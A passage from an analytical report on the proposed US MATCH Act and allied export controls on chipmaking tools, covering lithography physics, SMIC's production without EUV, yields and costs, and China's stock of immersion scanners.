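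The United States tried to close some of these gaps with its zero threshold of October 2023. In December 2024 it added about 140 organisations to the Entity List and issued the FDPR for chipmaking machines. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan as long as those countries ran comparable controls of their own.

American rulemaking on machines then stopped. ChinaTalk found no substantive update to the semiconductor controls after December 2024 and reports that the Trump administration considered relaxing some of them. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 on Chinese firms' access to clusters of AI chips, according to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland, but the rule did not cover chipmaking machines. By then Congress was trying to write the machine controls itself.

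### The text of the MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies a deadline to match American controls. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply US law to their exports. The bill's text has changed several times. A detailed recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June. Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's Republican sponsor, offered it as an amendment to the House defence bill.

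Under the June text, a machine or component is a chokepoint if US law can apply to it and the responsible agencies find that no "country of concern" produces it in high volume with capabilities comparable to American and allied products. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state can add more from an existing US list. A machine would still qualify if a Chinese toolmaker had delivered only a few working prototypes of a comparable one. The text doesn't say how many machines count as high volume.

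The test defines substitutes more narrowly than an economist would. It compares Chinese machines with foreign ones but doesn't cover whether a Chinese fab could reach the same result by a different process on older equipment. It also leaves out the harm a control could do to the countries applying it. Agencies would repeat their review every year, but the text fixes a minimum list based on US control categories as they stood on 1 January 2026. A Chinese breakthrough would therefore not automatically remove a machine from that list, even if the machine were no longer a chokepoint.

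An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), compared Chinese products with those of the "global market leader". Its minimum list was longer and included all equipment, software and parts that already needed a licence from the United States or an ally under a presumption of denial. The June text dropped that item. Even so, Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* predicts that the act will cover most of the DUV machines that Dutch controls still leave out.

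The June text calls for allies to impose countrywide controls on chokepoint equipment, with a presumption of denial. For certain plants, it calls for them to refuse almost everything that US law can reach, including for fabs that make advanced chips in a country of concern, the facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and Chinese toolmakers. It exempts existing fabs that foreign companies own and run, so a South Korean memory maker could keep equipping the plant it already has in China. An ally may use different legal forms if they have "the same practical effect".

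The timetable starts on the day the act becomes law:

1. American diplomats begin negotiations with allied supplier countries at once.
2. Within 90 days the agencies review which equipment and plants the controls should cover.
3. Within 120 days they report to Congress on the negotiations.
4. Within 240 days they either certify that all allied suppliers have adopted the controls or list those that have not.
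5. The secretary of commerce may extend the last deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps to comply.

If an ally fails, the secretary "shall" act, so applying US law is mandatory, but the secretary can choose how to do it. The options are to claim jurisdiction over the machines, remove the allies' existing exemptions or restrict the use of essential American components. The components that the agencies must assess include electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place, and deep ultraviolet light sources. The light source in the scanner from Veldhoven could therefore become the ground for refusing the sale.

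The American control can end once the ally adopts its own, but it must resume within 60 days if the agencies find that the ally has seriously weakened its rules or licensing. The text also states that it does not call for controls on American companies alone while allied controls remain weaker. This protects US toolmakers from a repeat of October 2022, when the United States restricted their sales before its allies adopted similar controls.

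Under the June text of the act, the whole section expires five years after enactment, though obligations already incurred continue. After that, the act would no longer restrict a president who wanted looser controls. ChinaTalk describes the act as making the controls almost impossible for a later president to reverse, but the text supports that only until the section expires.

| | Bills as introduced, April 2026 | House substitute, April 2026 | House defence amendment, June 2026 |
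|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment under countrywide control | Immersion DUV and cryogenic etching machines, from Tom's Hardware | No comparable high-volume production in a country of concern, measured against the global market leader; long minimum list | Same test, measured against US and allied products; shorter minimum list |
| Companies covered by name or by reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, from Tom's Hardware | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
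| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days in the Senate bill, from Zhang | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |

*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports the Senate bill's extension. Reports from late 2026 still differ on the deadline. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months, which fits 240 days, while UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным* reports 150 days. If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, the longer period would run until mid-August 2027 and the shorter one until mid-May.

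### Progress through Congress

Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July, Senator Banks's office posted a news report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the Senate's package of amendments to its defence bill would include the MATCH Act. The same day, Senator Wicker accused the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, of blocking the defence bill, in his office's *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (2026). Schumer also sponsors the MATCH Act, so the delay did not show that support for the chip controls had collapsed.

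On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act in the final defence package. Eastland reports that his approval was the last one needed, and that negotiators had also cleared two bills on AI chips, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so including the act makes it likely to become law.

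Negotiators changed little in the MATCH Act except the rules on servicing. Zhang describes a Senate version under which the United States would refuse licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese plants. According to Eastland, companies such as ASML will need American permission to service restricted machines but will no longer face an outright ban. The June text also requires licences for servicing, but it makes the agencies certify that they review these applications by the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of denial. If the final text keeps that requirement, replacing the ban with licensing may make little difference.

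The same day, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step on a shell bill meant to carry government funding and possibly the defence bill. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that Thune expected the text over the weekend of 5 and 6 December and votes the following week. Government funding runs out on 11 December. Democrats were still pressing for a provision to end funding for the war with Iran, so a dispute unrelated to chips could hold up the package.

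### Sponsors and allies

The bill's sponsors argue that partial controls have let Chinese chipmakers keep buying equipment. Representative Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, accuses China of exploiting American and allied equipment to modernise its military, Broadband Breakfast reports. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, also made a commercial case to the Dutch, telling a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls DUV lithography the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain and puts much of its hope in the limits on servicing.

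They also argue that uneven rules are unfair to American companies. If ASML and Tokyo Electron may service a fab that Lam Research must leave, the rule moves business from one allied country to another and does little to slow the fab. CNAS adds that the allies did not fix this earlier partly because whichever country moves first loses Chinese sales. Even governments that agree with the aim face that problem, and a common deadline could solve it.

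The Dutch government accepts export controls but objects to American control over Dutch exports. Its ministers had made two trips to Washington by June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the government wanted to stop the bill. Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress to condemn what they called extortionate provisions against close allies, according to Handelsblatt's *Niederlande laufen Sturm gegen US-Verbote für ASML*. They also warned that the bill would speed up China's move to its own machines, as ASML's finance chief had argued in October.

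By 4 December the cabinet had sent its own letter. In Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*, Prime Minister Rob Jetten calls the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules. Jetten declined to say whether the Netherlands might use ASML as leverage, but ruled nothing out.

The dispute has reached the rest of the European Union. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, published by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that relays Western agency reports, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Šefčovič also said that there was no leakage under European rules. This does not necessarily contradict the sponsors, who complain largely about machines that ASML sold to China lawfully. France's trade minister said that France would not act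 on impulse, but that all EU instruments remained available. Those instruments include a 2023 regulation that allows trade measures against a country that tries to coerce a member state.

Germany has a direct stake through two of ASML's suppliers, the optics company Zeiss and the laser company Trumpf. Both could also come under the rules, according to UA.News. ASML can't build its best machines without their parts.

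Japan has at least as much at stake as the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron earns a bigger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times, and Nikon makes the only other immersion scanners that the act would cover. Japan has aligned much of its equipment control list with the American one while presenting its controls as neutral between countries. A presumption of denial aimed openly at China would fit that policy less easily than a longer equipment list would. The clause on practical effect would let Japan comply without naming China, but Japan would still have to refuse the sales.

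### Reluctant allies in the Cold War

The United States has pressed its allies over export controls before. From 1950, it and most of its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which kept common lists of goods that members would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members made decisions unanimously and enforced the lists through their own laws. In the 1980s, one dispute arose when the United States wanted more than its allies had agreed to, and another when an ally failed to enforce what it had accepted.

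The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe when Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Ronald Reagan responded by banning American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, a legal claim similar to today's foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Manufacturers in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy had already signed contracts for turbines and compressors, many of them based on General Electric designs.

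The allies refused to comply. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a 1980 law to forbid companies to obey the American order. The United States cut several of the companies off from American supplies. In November, after less than five months, Reagan lifted the sanctions in exchange for allied promises to study and coordinate trade policy towards the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union completed the pipeline.

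European governments also resented that the United States was selling the Soviet Union grain while asking them to give up contracts. Critics of the MATCH Act now make a similar complaint about Nvidia, which the US government allowed to sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+. That complaint is now somewhat weaker because Nvidia has stopped selling those chips, Eastland reports, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of more advanced ones.

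The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers. CoCom rules barred the sale, and the sellers described the equipment in their export papers as a simpler type. A Japanese trading-company employee reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japan's trade ministry at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

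When the United States produced further evidence in 1987, Japan prosecuted those involved and banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The top two executives of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned. Japan also raised the penalties for export offences and hired more inspectors. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

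American pressure pushed Japan towards better enforcement of a rule it had already accepted and Toshiba Machine had broken. In 1982 the allies had accepted no such rule for the pipeline, and the pressure turned them against the United States. These cases suggest that the MATCH Act will meet more resistance over some machines than others, although two cases are limited evidence and Japan also had its huge American export market to protect. The Netherlands and Japan already license the best immersion scanners, so a demand to refuse more licences builds on an existing policy. A demand to stop selling older scanners, or to stop servicing lawfully delivered ones, is closer to the pipeline case.

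The United States has two advantages that it lacked in 1982. France's Alsthom could make General Electric's turbine rotors under licence, whereas ASML still depends on a plant in San Diego for its light sources. The act also gives allies months to write their own rules, while Reagan's order took effect within days. But neither advantage would help ASML if the Dutch government followed France's example and ordered it to honour its Chinese contracts, because ASML would then have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

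## What the ban on the best lithography machines prevents

The ban on EUV machines applies to every buyer in China. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that no EUV machine has gone to China since 2019. Chinese fabs could still buy immersion scanners, and SMIC has used them to make AI chips. But the ban forces SMIC to print its finest layers with light that is too coarse for them, which takes more machine time, ruins more chips and gets harder with every new node.

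In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). ASML denied this, and nobody has published evidence. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation, calibration and support (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). Chinese engineers could learn from a smuggled machine, but they would struggle to run it in production without ASML's help.

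### How the two machines print

In an immersion machine, a laser filled with argon and fluorine gas produces the 193-nanometre light in pulses. The light passes through the photomask, a column of lenses and a thin layer of purified water before it reaches the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in sync, so a narrow band of light sweeps across one rectangular area of the wafer after another.

The water shortens the light's wavelength to 134 nanometres because its refractive index for this light is about 1.44, as *The Fab visualizations* explains. The water also lets the lens focus light at angles where it would otherwise reflect back into the glass.

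An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second inside a vacuum chamber, turning each one into a plasma that gives off 13.5-nanometre light. Mirrors carry the light to the photomask, which is itself a mirror, and then to the wafer. Each mirror absorbs about 30 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. The source must therefore be extremely powerful, and the mirrors nearly perfect. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, says that if one of these mirrors were as large as the Earth, its biggest flaw would be less than two centimetres tall.

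A standard formula gives the finest regular pattern of lines that one exposure can print:

*smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

Pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture describes the range of angles over which the optics can collect and focus light. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the lighting, the mask and the resist. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but not below 0.25 for a single exposure.

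An immersion scanner uses 193-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. With a k1 of 0.27, its smallest half-pitch is 0.27 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 39 nanometres. A dry machine using the same light has an aperture of about 0.93, so its smallest half-pitch is about 56 nanometres.

A standard EUV machine has a much smaller aperture, 0.33, but its wavelength is so short that the same k1 gives a resolution of 11 nanometres. freeCodeCamp lists the rated resolution of ASML's NXE:3600D as 13 nanometres, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32. ASML's newest EUV model raises the aperture to 0.55 and can print lines of about 8 nanometres.

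Immersion machines can barely improve further under this formula. Even at the limit of 0.25, they could print lines no finer than 36 nanometres. A fab that wants finer lines without EUV has to build the pattern in several steps.

### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

The basic physics of EUV is public. Nikon and Canon worked on EUV as well as ASML, but they failed to build machines that made money for themselves and their customers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The same forecast dates the start of commercial development to 1997, when an industry consortium was formed. ASML had early machines from 2006, but commercial production with EUV machines began only in 2019, and TSMC used them for its 5 nm node in 2020.

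ASML could afford those years because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company. They also tested its machines in working fabs, where engineers learned which faults came from the scanner and which from other steps. A rival would need customers willing to give up wafers and staff time for testing, even though they can already buy a working machine from ASML.

The other barrier is ASML's hold over the most important of its roughly 5,100 suppliers. ASML owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its EUV mirrors, and the subsidiary works exclusively with ASML. ASML also bought Cymer, its light-source supplier, and its contracts forbid core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else. A competitor would therefore have to develop its own mirrors and light source as well as the scanner.

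### Printing one layer several times

Multi-patterning means forming one layer of a chip through several rounds of printing or etching. The most direct method splits the pattern between two photomasks:

1. Software assigns neighbouring lines to different masks, so that the lines on each mask are twice as far apart as in the finished layer.
2. The fab covers the wafer with a protective film and resist, prints the first mask and etches its lines into the film.
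3. It cleans the wafer, coats it again and prints the second mask so that the new lines fall between the old ones.
4. It etches the combined pattern into the material below.

Two exposures can halve the pitch, from about 77 nanometres to about 39 with an immersion scanner. Three or four masks can reduce it further, but each one has to line up with all the others.

Another method uses chemistry to double the number of lines. The fab prints temporary lines, say 80 nanometres apart, and coats them with a thin film that covers their tops and sides. It then etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line. When the fab dissolves the temporary lines, two thin walls remain for every line it printed, and the pitch falls to 40 nanometres. Repeating the process on these walls gives quadruple patterning and a pitch of 20 nanometres.

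The film sets the distance between the walls, so this method needs less exact alignment. But it makes only long parallel lines, which the fab has to cut in the right places to form a circuit. Each set of cuts may need another exposure or two.

Every extra exposure also requires another photomask and sends the wafer back through coating, developing, etching, cleaning and inspection. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, count more than 80 lithography steps for a modern 7 nm chip and say that a fab without EUV must use double or quadruple patterning on about a dozen critical layers. They estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many hours on immersion scanners per wafer as TSMC needs on its best EUV machines.

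Overlay error, the misalignment between successive patterns, is harder to fix than the added time. ASML's NXT:1980i, the most common immersion scanner in China, has an overlay of 2.5 nanometres when two different machines print the patterns, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. The Dutch limit of 1.5 nanometres refers to overlay when the same machine prints both, which is smaller. Early DUV machines had an overlay of 100 nanometres, SemiAnalysis reports, but even 2.5 nanometres matters when the features are small. If a fab prints alternate lines with two masks, aiming for gaps of 16 nanometres, and the second set lands 2.5 nanometres to one side, one gap shrinks to 13.5 nanometres and the next grows to 18.5. Wires that are too close can short-circuit, and unequal gaps also make signals travel at different speeds.

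Overlay error and variations in film thickness and line width all affect where an edge ends up. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* says the combined error becomes a more serious problem as fabs push multi-patterning further. The errors do not shrink along with the pattern, so a shift that takes up a sixth of a gap on a 7 nm chip would take up a quarter or a third of one on a finer chip.

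Small losses also multiply. Suppose each added exposure, with the steps around it, ruins 1 per cent of the dies. After 30 added exposures, 74 per cent survive (0.99 to the power of 30). A process that would otherwise yield 80 per cent then yields 59 per cent.

The ban does not set an absolute limit on how fine a node Chinese fabs can reach. Chinese researchers are openly studying 5 nm production with immersion scanners, according to the American Enterprise Institute report, and with enough steps a fab can print almost any regular set of lines. But each move to a finer node costs more and leaves fewer working chips. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 with immersion scanners alone, then began using EUV on a later version of that node in 2019 and used it again for 5 nm. The ban prevents SMIC from making the same switch, so it still has to rely on immersion scanners.

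### What SMIC has made without EUV

SMIC began shipping 7 nm chips in 2022 on a process it calls N+1. In 2023 Huawei put a chip made on SMIC's improved N+2 process into its flagship phone, and SemiAnalysis took this as evidence that the US controls of October 2022 were too loose to stop Chinese progress. The third version, N+3, was used to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

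Ahmad and Wagner (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, took apart a Kirin 9030 and found that its finest metal wiring had a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. This is less than half the finest pitch an immersion scanner can print in one exposure, so even two exposures would not be enough. A fab could reach it by printing lines 130 nanometres apart and then quadrupling their density. The pitch is tighter than the 36 nanometres in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which Intel makes on its much newer 18A process.

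But the finest wire on a chip is a poor guide to how many transistors fit on it. N+3's transistor density is 38 per cent lower than 18A's, Tom's Hardware reports. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6, a late version of 7 nm, but with more complexity, lower efficiency and weaker process control. The transistors hardly shrank from the previous version, according to Wccftech. SMIC gained density mainly by packing the wiring more tightly and by adapting the circuit designs to what its process could print.

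Reports of a "5 nm" process at SMIC probably refer to N+3, but a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested calls it "substantially less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The American Enterprise Institute report describes SMIC as still developing a 5 nm process. Based on the physical measurements, SMIC's best chips in 2026 have about the density that TSMC offered in 2020.

Huawei now also uses N+3 for an AI accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. It scheduled a version for training, the 950DT, for the last quarter of 2026. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, but most contained dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions cut off the supply. As that stockpile runs out, Huawei's output depends on what SMIC can make.

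SMIC may not be able to make chip features much smaller. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that, with its present tools, the company is "not able to shrink any more". Gilli and colleagues likewise argue that multi-patterning becomes less and less competitive for the critical layers at 5 nm and below.

### Yield and cost

SMIC does not publish its yields, so all the figures come from outside the company. In the most recent estimate, from December 2026, industry insiders cited by the Hindustan Times put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. The American Enterprise Institute report of April 2026 gives a yield "as low as" 20 per cent for SMIC's 5 nm process, but it took that figure from a press article of March 2025, before N+3 chips were on sale. The two estimates may describe different processes, or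 one process before and after a year of improvement.

Yield also falls as chips get larger. Suppose 80 per cent of small phone chips on a wafer work, and an accelerator die covers eight times the area. The large die works only if all eight phone-sized patches are free of faults, which has a probability of 0.8 to the power of 8, or 17 per cent. Designers can raise that figure by building in spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones. Still, a yield measured on phone processors will overstate the yield for accelerators made with the same process, and it is unclear which kind of chip each of the two estimates covers.

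The American Enterprise Institute report also says that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's. It does not say whether this is the cost of a wafer or of a working chip, and the difference is large:

*cost per working chip = cost per wafer ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)*

The figure probably refers to wafers rather than working chips. A yield of 20 per cent instead of 80 would by itself make each working chip four times as expensive. For the total to be only 45 per cent higher, SMIC's wafers would have to cost little more than a third as much as TSMC's, even though they go through more steps. If the figure does describe working chips, it already includes the poor yield, and adjusting for yield again would count it twice. The table gives the cost of a working chip under each assumption, relative to a foundry with an 80 per cent yield and the same number of dies per wafer.

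| Cost of a wafer | Yield 80% | Yield 40% | Yield 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other foundry | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 45% higher | 1.45 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

A Chinese accelerator die may thus cost about three times as much to make as a TSMC equivalent. Huawei can still sell its chips because its customers can't easily buy from TSMC or Nvidia. It expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, and strong demand had reportedly pushed up 950PR prices by about 20 per cent. SMIC earned $479 million in the second quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. High costs have not stopped production. The lost dies do more damage because money can't recover the wafers and machine time used to make them.

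### The immersion scanners China has bought

According to McGuire, Chinese chipmakers bought 15 to 20 immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. They had good reason to buy early because Dutch controls were tightening. But even after the NXT:1980i came under Dutch licensing in September 2024, officials still approved many sales.

The fullest count comes from Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. Their September 2026 report estimates that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 of ASML's immersion scanners between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* breaks the total down into about 270 of the NXT:1980i, 28 more advanced machines and about 45 older ones. About 90 of the NXT:1980i arrived in 2024 and 89 in 2025, together costing more than $13 billion, or about $73 million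 each. That is within the $60–80 million range Brown gives in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*.

The total counts imports by Chinese-owned companies and leaves out the fabs that foreign companies run in China. Brown and Khan did not subtract machines that owners have since retired or sold abroad, so the number now at work in Chinese-owned fabs could be lower than 343. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry, puts the number in operation at about 350 but does not explain how it was estimated, so it may not be an independent check on the total.

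ASML's accounts only partly support the estimate. They show that ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, and that China accounted for 41 and 33 per cent of the value of its system sales in those years. They don't show how many immersion machines went to China, which models they were or who bought them. Tom's Hardware concludes that the CTS figures are plausible but that nobody can reconstruct them from ASML's published data. If the CTS figures are right, Chinese-owned companies bought 70 per cent of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 and 68 per cent in 2025.

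The 2024 share has some separate support. The House Select Committee on the CCP examined toolmakers' sales to Chinese customers for a 2025 report and also found that ASML had sold most of its immersion machines to China. McGuire's count for 2024 comes from that report. Fedasiuk and Torres's figure of about 90 does not confirm the share, because they calculated it by applying the 70 per cent share to ASML's 129 machines.

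China's buying has slowed, and its share of ASML's system sales fell to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 per cent in the second. According to Lianhe Zaobao, ASML had attributed the high sales of 2024 partly to a backlog of earlier orders. But China keeps the machines it has already bought, and the 179 it bought in two years are more than it had bought in the whole decade before.

### From scanners to chips

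Fedasiuk and Torres tried to work out what the 90 scanners bought in 2024 could produce. A machine that prints 275 wafers an hour and never stops can make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year:

*275 × 24 × 365 ≈ 2.4 million*

Ninety machines could then make 216 million passes. But machines stop for maintenance and mask changes, and sometimes wait for wafers. ASML's figure for an earlier version of the NXT:1980i is more than 6,000 wafers a day, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*. That is about 2.2 million a year, and working fabs usually achieve less. At 70 per cent of their maximum, the 90 machines would make about 151 million passes.

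The number of wafers the 90 scanners could process in a year is their total yearly exposures divided by the number of immersion exposures each wafer needs. Fedasiuk and Torres do not state the number per wafer. At the high end, all 80 lithography steps use an immersion scanner and a dozen of them take four exposures instead of one, so each wafer needs 116 exposures. At the low end, the count of 80 already includes the repeated exposures and half of the 80 run on simpler machines, which leaves 40. The scanners could then process between 1.3 and 3.8 million wafers a year, which is similar to Fedasiuk and Torres's result of "several million".

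With 60 large dies per wafer and a yield of 40 per cent, this would mean 31 to 91 million working dies a year. That is about twenty to sixty times Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million, so it is clearly not a forecast of what China will make. The gap has several causes.

Most of China's immersion scanners make chips other than AI chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and its memory makers need immersion scanners too. Even SMIC's advanced lines use some of their wafers for phone processors. A new scanner also takes months to install and tune before production can start.

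The other machines in the fab limit output more than the scanners do. Multi-patterning needs much more etching, deposition and inspection, and American controls restrict Chinese advanced fabs' access to the best equipment for all three. A fab can process only as many wafers as its scarcest machine allows. SMIC plans to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of about 20,000. On the assumptions above, 6 to 17 immersion scanners could print that many, so the number of scanners does not seem to limit SMIC's advanced output today.

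Yield also strongly affects how many wafers Huawei needs. At a 40 per cent yield, its 1.6 million dies take about 67,000 wafers a year, or 28 per cent of the capacity implied by SMIC's plan. At 20 per cent, they take 133,000 wafers, or more than half of that capacity. At TSMC's usual 80 per cent, SMIC could make the same dies from 33,000 wafers.

Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C equivalents a year if the fab had enough of every other machine. Chinese fabs do not have enough of those machines now, but Brown expects China to learn to make its own etching and deposition equipment before it can make a good scanner. The existing scanner fleet would then matter much more. Chinese companies could also use more of that fleet for AI. CTS warns that they could upgrade older production lines, move scanners or key parts into restricted plants, or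 split the work between plants by sending half-finished wafers from one to another.

### The cost to China in quality and volume

In 2019 China's best logic process was two generations behind the leaders, according to McGuire. By November 2025 it was three behind, and the best node China could produce without capacity limits was five behind. SMIC has kept improving, but TSMC has moved from 7 nm to 2 nm over roughly the same years. The EUV ban is probably the main cause of the wider gap, although American controls on other equipment have contributed.

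The difference carries over to accelerators. McGuire put the processing power of China's best AI chip at 20 per cent of the best American one. Under Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, that figure would fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027. The ban would not account for all of that fall, because part of it depends on how many dies each company joins in one module. Still, making up for quality with volume would be hard, since Huawei needs five accelerators to match one from Nvidia at 20 per cent and would need 25 at 4 per cent. Even if SMIC achieved its fivefold expansion and Huawei used all of it for accelerators, China would only keep its present position relative to Nvidia.

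Older nodes also use more electricity per calculation, but this is less of a handicap for China than it would be elsewhere. China is adding energy capacity at about ten times the American pace, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025), which summarises a CNAS report. CNAS concluded that China could still narrow the compute gap by using multi-patterning on a large scale.

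Production is still small. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware expects demand to exceed that. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic chips, and it used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Fifteen Chinese companies are competing for its 7 nm lines (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of it may limit output before the supply of logic dies does.

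Analysts often measure the total stock of AI chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. In October 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China had Chinese-designed chips equal to about one million H100s, while the United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million. Chinese developers could use the equivalent of almost another million through data centres in South-East Asia. These numbers are rough. SMIC made only part of the Chinese stock, which also includes accelerators with TSMC dies.

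Whether this gap lasts depends on the immersion scanners. Brown says that China's present fleet could not match American production at any time up to 2035, and would reach about a tenth of it even if China used every machine for AI chips. That estimate makes sense only if American output keeps growing very fast, because at 100,000 accelerators per scanner, the 270 NXT:1980i machines alone could support 27 million Ascend 910C equivalents a year. If China kept importing scanners at its 2024 and 2025 rate, Brown thinks it could come close to parity in about ten years, provided that American growth slowed and China gave AI chips priority over other chips.

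@lithos_graphein sees less urgency, arguing that the chips China can make with immersion scanners will become obsolete as other countries move ahead, so the United States gains by waiting. The falling ratio in McGuire's figures supports that argument for the most powerful accelerators. The argument is weaker for running existing models, because a large number of mediocre chips can still serve many users. More scanners would help China most with this work, as long as China could keep the machines running.

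## The parts, service and chemicals that keep machines running

A scanner can work for decades if engineers maintain it. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, about 95 per cent of the machines it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The company's annual results show that service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales that year. IO+ reports that ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Although governments can't take back the scanners China has bought, they can try to block maintenance.

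### What servicing consists of

A scanner drifts out of adjustment as its lenses warm up and its moving parts wear. Engineers print test patterns, measure them and correct the focus, the lens settings and the position of the stage that carries the wafer. ASML's software makes many of these corrections automatically, in some cases for each wafer. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace parts.

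The light source has the most precise schedule because its parts wear a little with every pulse. An electric discharge inside a chamber of gas produces the light, and it gradually erodes the electrodes and contaminates the gas. Cymer announced in 2017 that a new chamber design had extended the interval between services from 30 billion pulses to 40 billion. A busy fab took seven to eight months to reach 30 billion, which is about 4 billion pulses a month. The life of other parts follows from the same rate:

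*months of use = rated pulses ÷ pulses per month*

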